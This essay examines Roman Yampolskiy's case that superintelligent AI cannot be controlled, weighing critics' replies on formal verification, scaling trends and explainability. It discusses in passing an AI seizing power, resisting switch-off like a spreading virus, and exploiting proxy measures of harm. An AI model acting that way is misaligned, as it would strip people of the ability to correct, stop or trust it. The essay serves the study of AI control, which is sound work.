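# Roman Yampolskiy on the Future of Life Institute Podcast: The Case That Advanced AI Cannot Be Controlled

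## The two interviews and what Yampolskiy claims

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded the Cyber Security Lab. He also works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and holds one of the field's most pessimistic positions, that people could not keep control of an AI much smarter than themselves. He worked on security first. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (2018), he described his doctoral work on telling human players from bots in online poker rooms. He went on to ask whether security methods could keep up as the machines grew more capable.

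The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of powerful technologies. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and Yampolskiy signed it. Over the next eleven months he appeared twice on the institute's podcast. The host, Gus Docker, studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, according to the institute's *Gus Docker* page.

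The first conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety*, appeared on 26 May 2023 and has nine chapters. It opens with fifteen minutes on objections to AI safety. Later chapters cover impossibility results (proofs that no method can do a certain thing under stated assumptions), how much risk a civilisation should accept, whether AI progress is exponential or will flatten into an S-curve, and whether AI accidents will become more common. One of the last chapters is about whether anyone will ever know who was right.

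The second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024), came out on 2 February 2024 and has thirteen chapters. A Shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and AI researchers use it to depict a language model as something alien behind a friendly mask. The episode then turns to scaling laws, whether anyone can explain what a model does, and the evidence that AI is uncontrollable, which gets about eight minutes. Later chapters cover verification, whether AI will turn out well-behaved by default, building human-like AI, and accidents. The institute's pages for the two episodes have no transcripts, so the reasoning below comes from Yampolskiy's papers and from transcribed interviews, named at each point.

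### The claim

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that is smarter than any person in every domain. Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system and to undo what it does. Yampolskiy set two requirements for success in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), an interview with the podcast's earlier host, Lucas Perry. Humanity as a whole must be able to reverse any change that happens, and it must face no existential danger, meaning no threat of extinction or permanent ruin.

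Yampolskiy treats alignment, making an AI system's aims match what people want, as only one proposed route to safety and control. An earlier one was hard-coded rules, like the laws of robotics in science fiction. Perry found this ordering odd because defining "safe" requires some appeal to human values. But the distinction matters to Yampolskiy's argument. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop on a highway and it obeys literally, it brakes in the middle of traffic, and the passenger is hurt despite being in control. A machine that knows its owner's preferences and acts on its own judgement of what would be best might do better, Yampolskiy told Perry, but the owner has handed over control. An aligned superintelligence of this second kind could therefore benefit people and still support his thesis that advanced AI cannot be controlled.

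Yampolskiy's claim is about keeping control of general systems, though both critics and admirers tend to leave out its limits. The makers of a chess program can measure its performance with a single number and see whether a change made it better or worse, and Yampolskiy granted in 2018 that people can control such systems. On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, in September 2026, he gave the example of a tool that books flights. Its makers can list the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a departure after the date of arrival, and test for each. Nobody can write that list for a machine that does new physics. The existence of safe narrow tools therefore does not refute him. He also doesn't think that combining safe tools guarantees a safe system, because two secure programs joined together often have a vulnerability that neither had alone.

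The claim also depends on how much smarter the AI is than people. Yampolskiy said in 2021 that a difference of five IQ points matters little and that people already live with such differences. He had in mind systems thousands or millions of times smarter. He didn't say at what point control would fail, which makes the claim hard to test on existing machines. In 2026 he spoke of something smarter than everyone combined, which is a higher bar than "smarter than any person".

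Yampolskiy also told Hagens that a superintelligence kept under control indefinitely would be a "perpetual safety machine", as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to never make a single mistake as it kept learning, improving itself and dealing with malicious people.

### Why ask whether the problem is solvable

Yampolskiy complained to Perry that AI safety researchers had produced a hundred proposals for separate sub-problems, but nobody had shown that the whole problem could be solved. His model was early computer science, when Alan Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems. Mathematicians and physicists kept working after finding such limits in their own fields, and they had a better idea of what not to attempt.

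Whether advanced AI can be controlled would change what people ought to do. If control needs only more researchers and more time, then funding them is sensible. If it is impossible, every advance in AI brings an unsolvable problem closer, and another billion dollars in grants will not help. Yampolskiy asked Perry whether anyone should have built a nuclear weapon if physicists had known for certain that it would ignite the whole atmosphere. Perry replied that rivalry between companies and between states would make stopping impossible anyway. Yampolskiy agreed that stopping was also impossible, but denied that this made control any more possible.

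Perry's better question was about degrees of certainty. A proof that nobody can be 100% certain of a system's behaviour still allows very high confidence, which people rely on all the time. Yampolskiy answered that a system making a billion decisions a minute will fail on its first day even if it is almost perfectly safe. At one error in a trillion decisions, such a system would still make about 1.4 errors a day. People tolerate far higher failure rates in ordinary software because the damage can be repaired, as when a bank replaces a stolen card number, but nobody could undo human extinction.

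That reply is fair as far as it goes, but it is about errors in general, and the claim requires errors that nobody can undo. Most failures of most systems can be undone. The comparison with perpetual motion has the same problem. Suppose the chance of permanently losing control is one in a thousand every year. The chance of keeping control for a thousand years is then about 37%, and it falls towards zero over longer periods. But if the yearly chance of losing control starts at one in a hundred and halves each year, the chance of keeping control forever is about 98%. Eventual loss of control is therefore certain only if the yearly risk does not shrink fast enough. Yampolskiy thinks the risk will grow, because the gap between people and machines will grow, but that is a premise about AI that arithmetic cannot establish.

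### The objections to AI safety

Yampolskiy had surveyed the objections twice before Docker's first episode opened with them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted them into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research itself, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) covered many more and arranged them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", a scheme that assumes each objection is wrong.

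The most common objection is that the danger is too far off to worry about. A well-known comparison likens it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy answers that nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe either. If that takes longer than building the machines, the danger remains even if they are far off. The 2023 survey also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that a better comparison is planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

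This is enough to answer the claim that superintelligence is centuries away, and the passage of time has strengthened that answer. In September 2026 Yampolskiy expected AI systems to begin improving themselves in earnest around 2027. But a stronger version of the objection does not depend on how far off superintelligence is. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote at length, put the chance of things going well by default at 90% in 2019. He expected AI to advance gradually and to fail in small ways before it could fail in fatal ones, so that people would notice and correct it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that this is "not necessarily true" and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. They are right, but this does not show that Shah's expectation is wrong, and someone who holds that control is impossible has to show that.

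Other critics say that other problems matter more, such as climate change, pandemics, or the harm that biased algorithms do now. Yampolskiy replied in 2021 that AGI will probably arrive before the worst of climate change, and that a safe superintelligence would help solve all the other problems, so money spent on AI safety is indirectly spent on them too.

The second answer is hard to reconcile with his main thesis. If nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody can count on one to fix the climate. The thesis also strengthens the critics' objection. In a careful version of that objection, close to one that the 2023 survey quotes from the writer Magnus Vinding, what matters is the expected value of working on the problem, which depends on whether the work can succeed. Research into controlling a superintelligence is worth little if control is impossible. The point about timing still holds,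 as does the case for not building a superintelligence, which costs no research money and does not compete with vaccines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have a stronger argument when they say that much safety work serves both present and future systems.

A third group doubts that machines can become so capable. The computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that each new problem needs its own algorithm and that no algorithm can beat all others on every problem. The 2023 survey counters by citing the mathematician Olle Häggström, who saw no rational ground for ruling out a general-purpose method forever. Others point out that intelligence must have physical limits, and Yampolskiy replies that limits above the human level would not protect people. Both replies are good. His argument that even a tiny probability multiplied by an infinite stake outweighs any doubt is much weaker, because it would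 require people to take every far-fetched catastrophe seriously.

Vinding's doubt is harder to answer. He thought it very unlikely that any single machine would outgrow a whole civilisation, with its people, institutions, tools and other machines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine would be free of fatigue and of human cognitive limits. That shows how it could outdo one person, but not how it could outdo eight billion people equipped with machines nearly as good, which it would have to do for people to lose control over everything.

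Yampolskiy also rejects the belief that people can always switch a machine off. He argues that computer viruses are a very feeble kind of malevolent AI, and nobody can simply switch those off. The comparison fits a program that has already spread to computers its makers do not run, but it applies less well to one that still needs its makers' data centre.

Finally, critics charge that people who warn about AI have interests of their own. Some have accused Elon Musk of talking up the danger to increase sales, and one writer called the Future of Life Institute, which published these interviews, "half-scammy". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a niche and unintuitive subject would be a strange way to get rich, and that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before one such accusation. In 2021, Yampolskiy had already made a similar charge against AI developers, arguing that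 they have salaries, stock options and reputations at stake and that tobacco companies once vouched for cigarettes. He also acknowledged that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished, and suggested that juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence.

Yampolskiy has the stronger argument about money, and motives do not settle the question anyway. But people can be biased without being greedy. The 2023 survey itself reports the worry that only people persuaded by the first arguments go on to hear the deeper ones, so believers end up surrounded by people who agree with them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy use this to explain why sceptics argue so poorly, but it applies just as well to their own side. In an earlier paper, Yampolskiy chose his experts in a way that ensures they will agree. He discounted most AI researchers as "wrong experts" because they do not work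 on safety, and wrote that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

Most of these replies rely on a rule about the burden of proof. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that developers must show their product is safe, and that nobody has to prove it dangerous first. Regulators apply the same rule to drugs. It is a reasonable basis for caution, but it doesn't support the further claim that safety can never be proven.

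### From a pause to a permanent ban

In 2021 Yampolskiy was still asking for time. He suggested to Perry that the world might postpone the technology and "take five years to think about it". In the paper of that year, he floated a "temporary moratorium on AGI (but not AI) research" to raise the chances of making AGI safe, and compared it to the moratorium on human cloning. The same paper lists "AI can't be safe" among the objections to safety work, with the reply that "not trying is the first step towards failure". As late as 2023 he and Ambartsoumean called uncontrollability something "to be resolved, not resigned to", and that March he signed a letter asking for a pause. By June 2024 he was gloomier. He saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligence, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

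Yampolskiy told Hagens in September 2026, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." He no longer expects that any amount of time would produce a controllable superintelligence, so he thinks a moratorium with an end date would only delay the disaster. He would ban all training aimed at general superintelligence but allow narrow systems, each trained only to solve one problem, such as protein folding.

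His view of whether the research can be stopped has also changed. In 2021 he agreed with Perry that stopping it was probably impossible without suppressing civilisation. Five years later he said that "not doing things is very easy", but added that every laboratory would have to stop at once and that the United States and China would have to press them to do so. He thought self-interest might persuade the two governments, because whoever builds something more capable than all of humanity is no longer in charge. He was also encouraged by a letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the government for the means to slow down.

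A ban of this kind requires a line between narrow tools and general systems. Yampolskiy himself wrote in 2021, in response to the suggestion that AI could remain "just a tool", that the boundary between tool and AGI is "very fuzzy" and likely to shift as the tool gains abilities. A rough boundary could be enough for a five-year moratorium, but under a permanent ban it would have to be redrawn for as long as people keep improving their tools.

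## Mathematical arguments that control is impossible

Yampolskiy uses mathematics to defend much of his case for a permanent ban. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he collected impossibility results from thirteen fields, ranging from control theory to astronomy, and argued that controlling an advanced AI would require solving several problems already known to be unsolvable. Few people dispute the theorems, but there is disagreement about whether control requires what they rule out.

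### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, which is known as the halting problem. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no checker can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have the property. This includes safety, because safety is a property of a program's behaviour. A checker can still count a program's lines or search for a forbidden word, because those are properties of its text.

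To prove this for safety, suppose a checker could correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. For any program T and any input, one can write a wrapper that runs T on that input in a sealed simulation, where T can do no harm, and then does something harmful if T stops. The wrapper is unsafe exactly when T stops, so checking the wrapper would show whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intuitive version, in which a program runs a built-in copy of the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

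Watching the program run doesn't help either, because no fixed waiting time is long enough for all programs. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, Yampolskiy imagined an inspector who watches a piece of code for ten minutes and declares it friendly, when it may decide to kill him in the eleventh.

Critics accept all of this but reply that engineers do not have to judge all programs, because they choose which ones to build. They can write software in a form that is easy to analyse and use a checker that approves only what it can prove safe. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, and refuse some programs that would have run correctly. Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this point, agreed that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a machine that had arrived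 from outer space, but he denied that this was the task.

Yampolskiy accepted the point in theory but disputed that it held in practice. He wrote in 2020 that about 10,000 people attended a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 of them went to its safety workshop. If safety-minded researchers are 1% of the field and ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have roughly a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance that people will face what he calls an arbitrary AI. He told Perry in 2021 that perhaps ten in a hundred AGI projects had a safety team, so "in many ways, we are getting arbitrary code".

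But "arbitrary" means something different in Rice's theorem, where the checker must work on every possible program. A careless company produces one particular program, and proving it safe isn't impossible just because nobody has tried. A cautious checker would reject the program. Yampolskiy may well be right that companies would release it anyway, but then the obstacle is that nobody makes them use the checker. His evidence for that is a headcount at a conference.

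### Predicting a smarter system

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offered his own proof that a system smarter than people is unpredictable, meaning that people cannot precisely and consistently foresee its actions, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all of its decisions.

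It seems doubtful that anyone who can predict a system must be as smart as the system. Someone who runs an exact copy of a program on the same inputs can learn its next output without understanding anything about it. Even if the claim is true, the argument shows only that people cannot predict every decision a smarter system makes. A weak chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves. Yampolskiy himself notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew that it would try to win even though they did not know which moves it would make. He also writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and he quotes two people who expected to predict much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that anyone who knew the values of a superintelligence's creators could work out roughly what kind of world it would bring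 about. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from the laws of physics and excluding whatever they forbid.

Controlling a system mostly requires foreseeing its outcomes and limits. The owner of a chess program doesn't know its next move, but does know that it won't empty a bank account, because it can only output moves.

Still, the chess comparison partly supports Yampolskiy. The weak player can predict defeat but cannot prevent it, and can predict it only because the opponent's goal is obvious. Yampolskiy points out that developers may know a real system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", and that most ways of reaching any goal have harmful side effects. These are serious worries, but they concern whether developers can find out what an AI is aiming at and restrict what it can do, and the proof doesn't address either question.

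### Four kinds of control and the order to disobey

In the 2020 paper, which addresses control directly, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a self-driving car brakes on the highway when its passenger says "stop". Under implicit control, it shows some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that a workout would do them good.

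Yampolskiy set out to show that none of the four can guarantee people both safety and control. For explicit control, he used a paradox in which someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it is not following orders. Either way it fails to carry out an order, so nobody has complete explicit control over it.

The paradox comes from the order itself. An officer who tells a soldier "Disobey me!" creates the same paradox, and armies still function. A machine could treat the order as meaningless and wait for one it can follow. Its owner could still direct it, correct it, switch it off and undo its actions.

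Yampolskiy makes a different argument about delegating control to a superintelligent adviser. He wrote that the adviser's values must differ from ours, because an adviser with the same values "would not be very useful", and that people are neither safe nor in control as long as the values differ. But a doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still be useful, because the doctor knows more about medicine. People who leave every decision to a machine have given up control by definition, but this does not show that they must give it up.

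Yampolskiy gave no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, the two kinds developers would most want. He described them as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He also allowed that developers might give up some capability to keep some control, and that the resulting system could "be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

A year later, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed more than forty results, including Yampolskiy's own, in a table in *Impossibility Results in AI*. The table gives each result's name and source, and marks whether anyone has proved it with yes, no or a tilde for "not rigorous", sometimes with a condition attached. Another column gives the mechanism behind the result. Deduction covers limits on what reasoning can establish with certainty, and induction covers limits on what anyone can learn from finite experience. Indistinguishability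 means different inner workings can produce the same data, a tradeoff means nobody can fully meet all the goals at once, and intractability means a computation would take too long. The last column, for domain, separates formal mathematical models ("symbolic") from systems that learn from observation ("data"). Five of the entries matter most here.

| Result | Proven? | Mechanism | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
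| Rice's theorem | Yes | Deduction | Symbolic |
| Unverifiability | Yes | Deduction | Symbolic |
| Arrow's theorem on voting | Yes | Tradeoffs | Symbolic |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Yes, with a tilde: "definition of superhuman?" | Induction | Data |
| Uncontrollability of AI | Yes, with a tilde: "under degenerate conditions" | Deduction | Data |

The degenerate conditions are self-contradictory orders, like "Disobey!" Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof covers only explicit control, and that it applies equally to control over other people and even to self-control. They call for more research on the other three kinds of control. They also weaken an argument Yampolskiy made in 2020 using the good regulator theorem from cybernetics. According to the theorem, the simplest of the best possible regulators of a system must contain a model of that system, and Yampolskiy had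 argued that people cannot model a superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they ask how much certainty would be enough. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that "advanced AI cannot be controlled".

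### Who checks the checker

The critics' best answer to Rice's theorem is a cautious checker, but Yampolskiy had already argued against relying on one. A verifier is a person or program that checks whether a proof or a piece of software is correct. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, pointed out that a verifier can make mistakes too, so it needs a verifier of its own, which in turn needs another. Each check raises confidence, but never to 100%, and the last verifier is usually a human whose brain nobody can verify. Having a program verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could make it wrongly certify its own correctness. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors.

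The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think people can stop the regress early. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks formal proofs is only 300 lines long. They propose that powerful AI should consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and that hardware should refuse to run anything else. An AI may write the code and the proof, since no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. It may not write the checker, and people stay in charge of the specification.

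Yampolskiy's regress still applies to this scheme, and he is right that certainty stays below 100%, as it does even for arithmetic. But the regress is much less worrying here, because the remaining doubt concerns 300 lines of code, which thousands of people can read, and the machine that runs them. The machine is the weaker point, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the hardware.

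The plan needs AI that is very good at finding proofs, and Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to rapid progress. One AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath collection of formal proofs in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. Checking proofs is easier, and the time the 300-line program needs to do it grows only in proportion to a proof's length. Yampolskiy had listed enormous proofs among the obstacles to verification, citing one of 200 terabytes, but length alone is a weak reason to think that nobody could check a safety proof.

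Somebody still has to build a powerful system that a proof can cover. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers finishes after a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem does not arise. One could in principle test it on every possible input, but an input of just 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, allows more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore propose a "judge" program that examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The guarantee no longer holds once the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that acts over many steps, because the loop might never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. Forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps would make the question decidable again. Melo and colleagues add that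 a decidable question can still have a bad answer, and that they have assumed a correct judge.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this works only for a system that doesn't change. An AGI would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe under modification. A second AGI acting as supervisor doesn't help, because it would need the same checking. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

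The critics' answer to Rice applies here too, since nobody has to permit arbitrary rewrites. A fixed checker outside the system could require a proof for each update and block those without one. Gumbau Mezquita treats proof-carrying code as one of several ways to contain an AI, each of which gives up some freedom to change, some speed or some exactness. The theorem therefore implies that safety requires sacrifices, which could be large. In 2020 Yampolskiy claimed that "restricted intelligence can't outperform", so that developers who accepted these restrictions would lose to those who didn't. That could be true, but it is a prediction about competition that he did not prove.

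### Can anyone define "safe"?

The claim "this AI will not harm anyone" cannot be stated as exactly as a mathematical theorem. Mathematicians agree on what a theorem's terms mean before anyone proves it, and a computer can check each step of the proof against the definitions.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one of the main difficulties of its own programme. The paper defines a guarantee as having three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification within the model. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the model would have to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice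 it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises for a measure like this tends to find the cases where it doesn't match the actual harm.

Narrower properties are much easier to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Each would remove one route to disaster. Many such safeguards would make people much safer, but would protect them only from dangers somebody had thought of.

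The model of the world can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one in a million per step, that is about 90% after 100,000 steps. They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to seize power only in a predictable enough world, and that sufficiently accurate models of such a world must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where people couldn't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest requiring the proof to hold for a range of things that people might do, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the proof harder to obtain.

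### Conflicting values

Even with a perfect verifier, someone would have to decide what it should verify. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Yampolskiy drew a broad lesson from this in 2021, telling the Future of Life Institute that no vote can give everyone what they want and that alignment therefore has no target. He said that eight billion people disagree and change their minds, and that the values they did agree on might be unsafe.

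Avoiding catastrophe takes far less agreement than fully satisfying everyone's preferences, which is clearly impossible even without Arrow's theorem. Almost everyone ranks survival above extinction, and any sensible voting rule will do the same. Yampolskiy's two requirements, that humanity can undo changes and faces no existential danger, leave people free to disagree about nearly everything else. To accommodate that disagreement, he has proposed giving each person a virtual world that runs on their own values, though he admits that this does not settle who controls the computers running those worlds.

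People would find it harder to agree on the undo button than on survival. Those who have gained from a change will want to keep it, and Arrow's theorem means that no voting rule will handle every such dispute well. People still use courts and elections, which don't handle every dispute well either. They would need a procedure that most of them accept and that works before the change becomes permanent.

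## What measurements of AI models show

Yampolskiy's theorems hold regardless of what today's models can do. But his case also relies on claims that researchers can check against real machines, above all the claim that AI will keep pulling ahead of people. Four testable questions came up in Docker's two episodes: whether progress is exponential or levelling off, whether anyone can explain what a model does, whether models behave well by default, and whether a more human-like design would be safer.

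### Exponential or S-curve?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. To score its predictions, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then average the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of one half after seeing the first three words, its error on that word, called the loss, is 0.69. If the probability is one in ten, the loss is 2.30.

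A scaling law is a measured relationship between this error and a model's size, data and computing power. Suppose the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing power then cuts the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the error would take about a million times the computing power. Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing resources, or methods that get more out of the same resources.

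OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on 22 November 2026. The record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, with the loss measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that OpenAI's models give to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

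Before that, the curve had been close to flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The curve misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems, so anyone watching only this curve in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress was leveling off in an S-curve. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. When Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released that company's falling loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he also warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

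The sudden drop may also be less dramatic than it looks. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep stretch is mostly delayed progress and a poor basis for forecasts. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers suspect this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

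One question in the 2024 episode was whether scaling laws would hold for agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. That was already half of what one forecaster had expected for the end of 2026, as the forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

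These figures link ability to a date rather than to computing power, so they are not strictly a scaling law. They also rest partly on estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time barely changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

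Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that this growth is exponential, and the record since then supports him. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that, without a bend in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. For the same reason, no one can rule out a bend in 2027.

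AI agents' results on paid work have also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work. METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's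 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This pattern makes sense, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It also matters for Yampolskiy's claim, since a machine that outdoes all of humanity would need good judgement about what to try next. AI may itself help to close the gap. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

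METR already calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Adding longer tasks would fix that for a while, but METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so the method can't cover tasks that no person can do. The measurements support Yampolskiy's premise that machines are catching up fast, but they can't show how far machines will surpass people.

### Complete or understandable

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that some decisions of an advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and understandable to a person. For example, a bank's neural network might weigh 100 facts about an applicant and refuse a loan. A printout of all 100 facts and their weights would be accurate but too complicated for a person to understand. The bank will instead say something like "you have bad credit", which is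 clear but leaves out 98 or 99 of the facts, and the network might have decided differently if it had used only the one or two that the bank mentions.

To show that the problem is unavoidable, Yampolskiy compared explaining a decision to compressing a file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a string can represent a decision and everything that went into it, some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the full record.

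The counting is correct, but it shows only that strings with no pattern can't be compressed. A network that predicts well has found patterns. Yampolskiy also granted that an AI could stick to decisions it can explain, but objected that these would be worse, so his argument allows for explainable AI that performs less well.

People also rarely need the whole explanation. A regulator who suspects the bank of racial bias can change the race on a thousand applications and see whether the answers change. The regulator can then learn whether race affects the answers while learning almost nothing about how the network works. But this method depends on knowing what to ask, and someone overseeing a much smarter machine may not.

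Perry raised a better objection in the 2021 Future of Life Institute interview. Parents simplify their reasons for small children, and the children are usually safe because their parents care about them. Yampolskiy agreed that such an arrangement was possible, but repeated that anyone who accepts it has surrendered control. He thereby concedes that people might be safe with a machine they do not understand, but their safety would depend on whether the machine cares about them. Children also have teachers, relatives and courts to protect them, who understand parents and can step in when one is cruel, whereas nobody would understand a superintelligence well enough to do the same.

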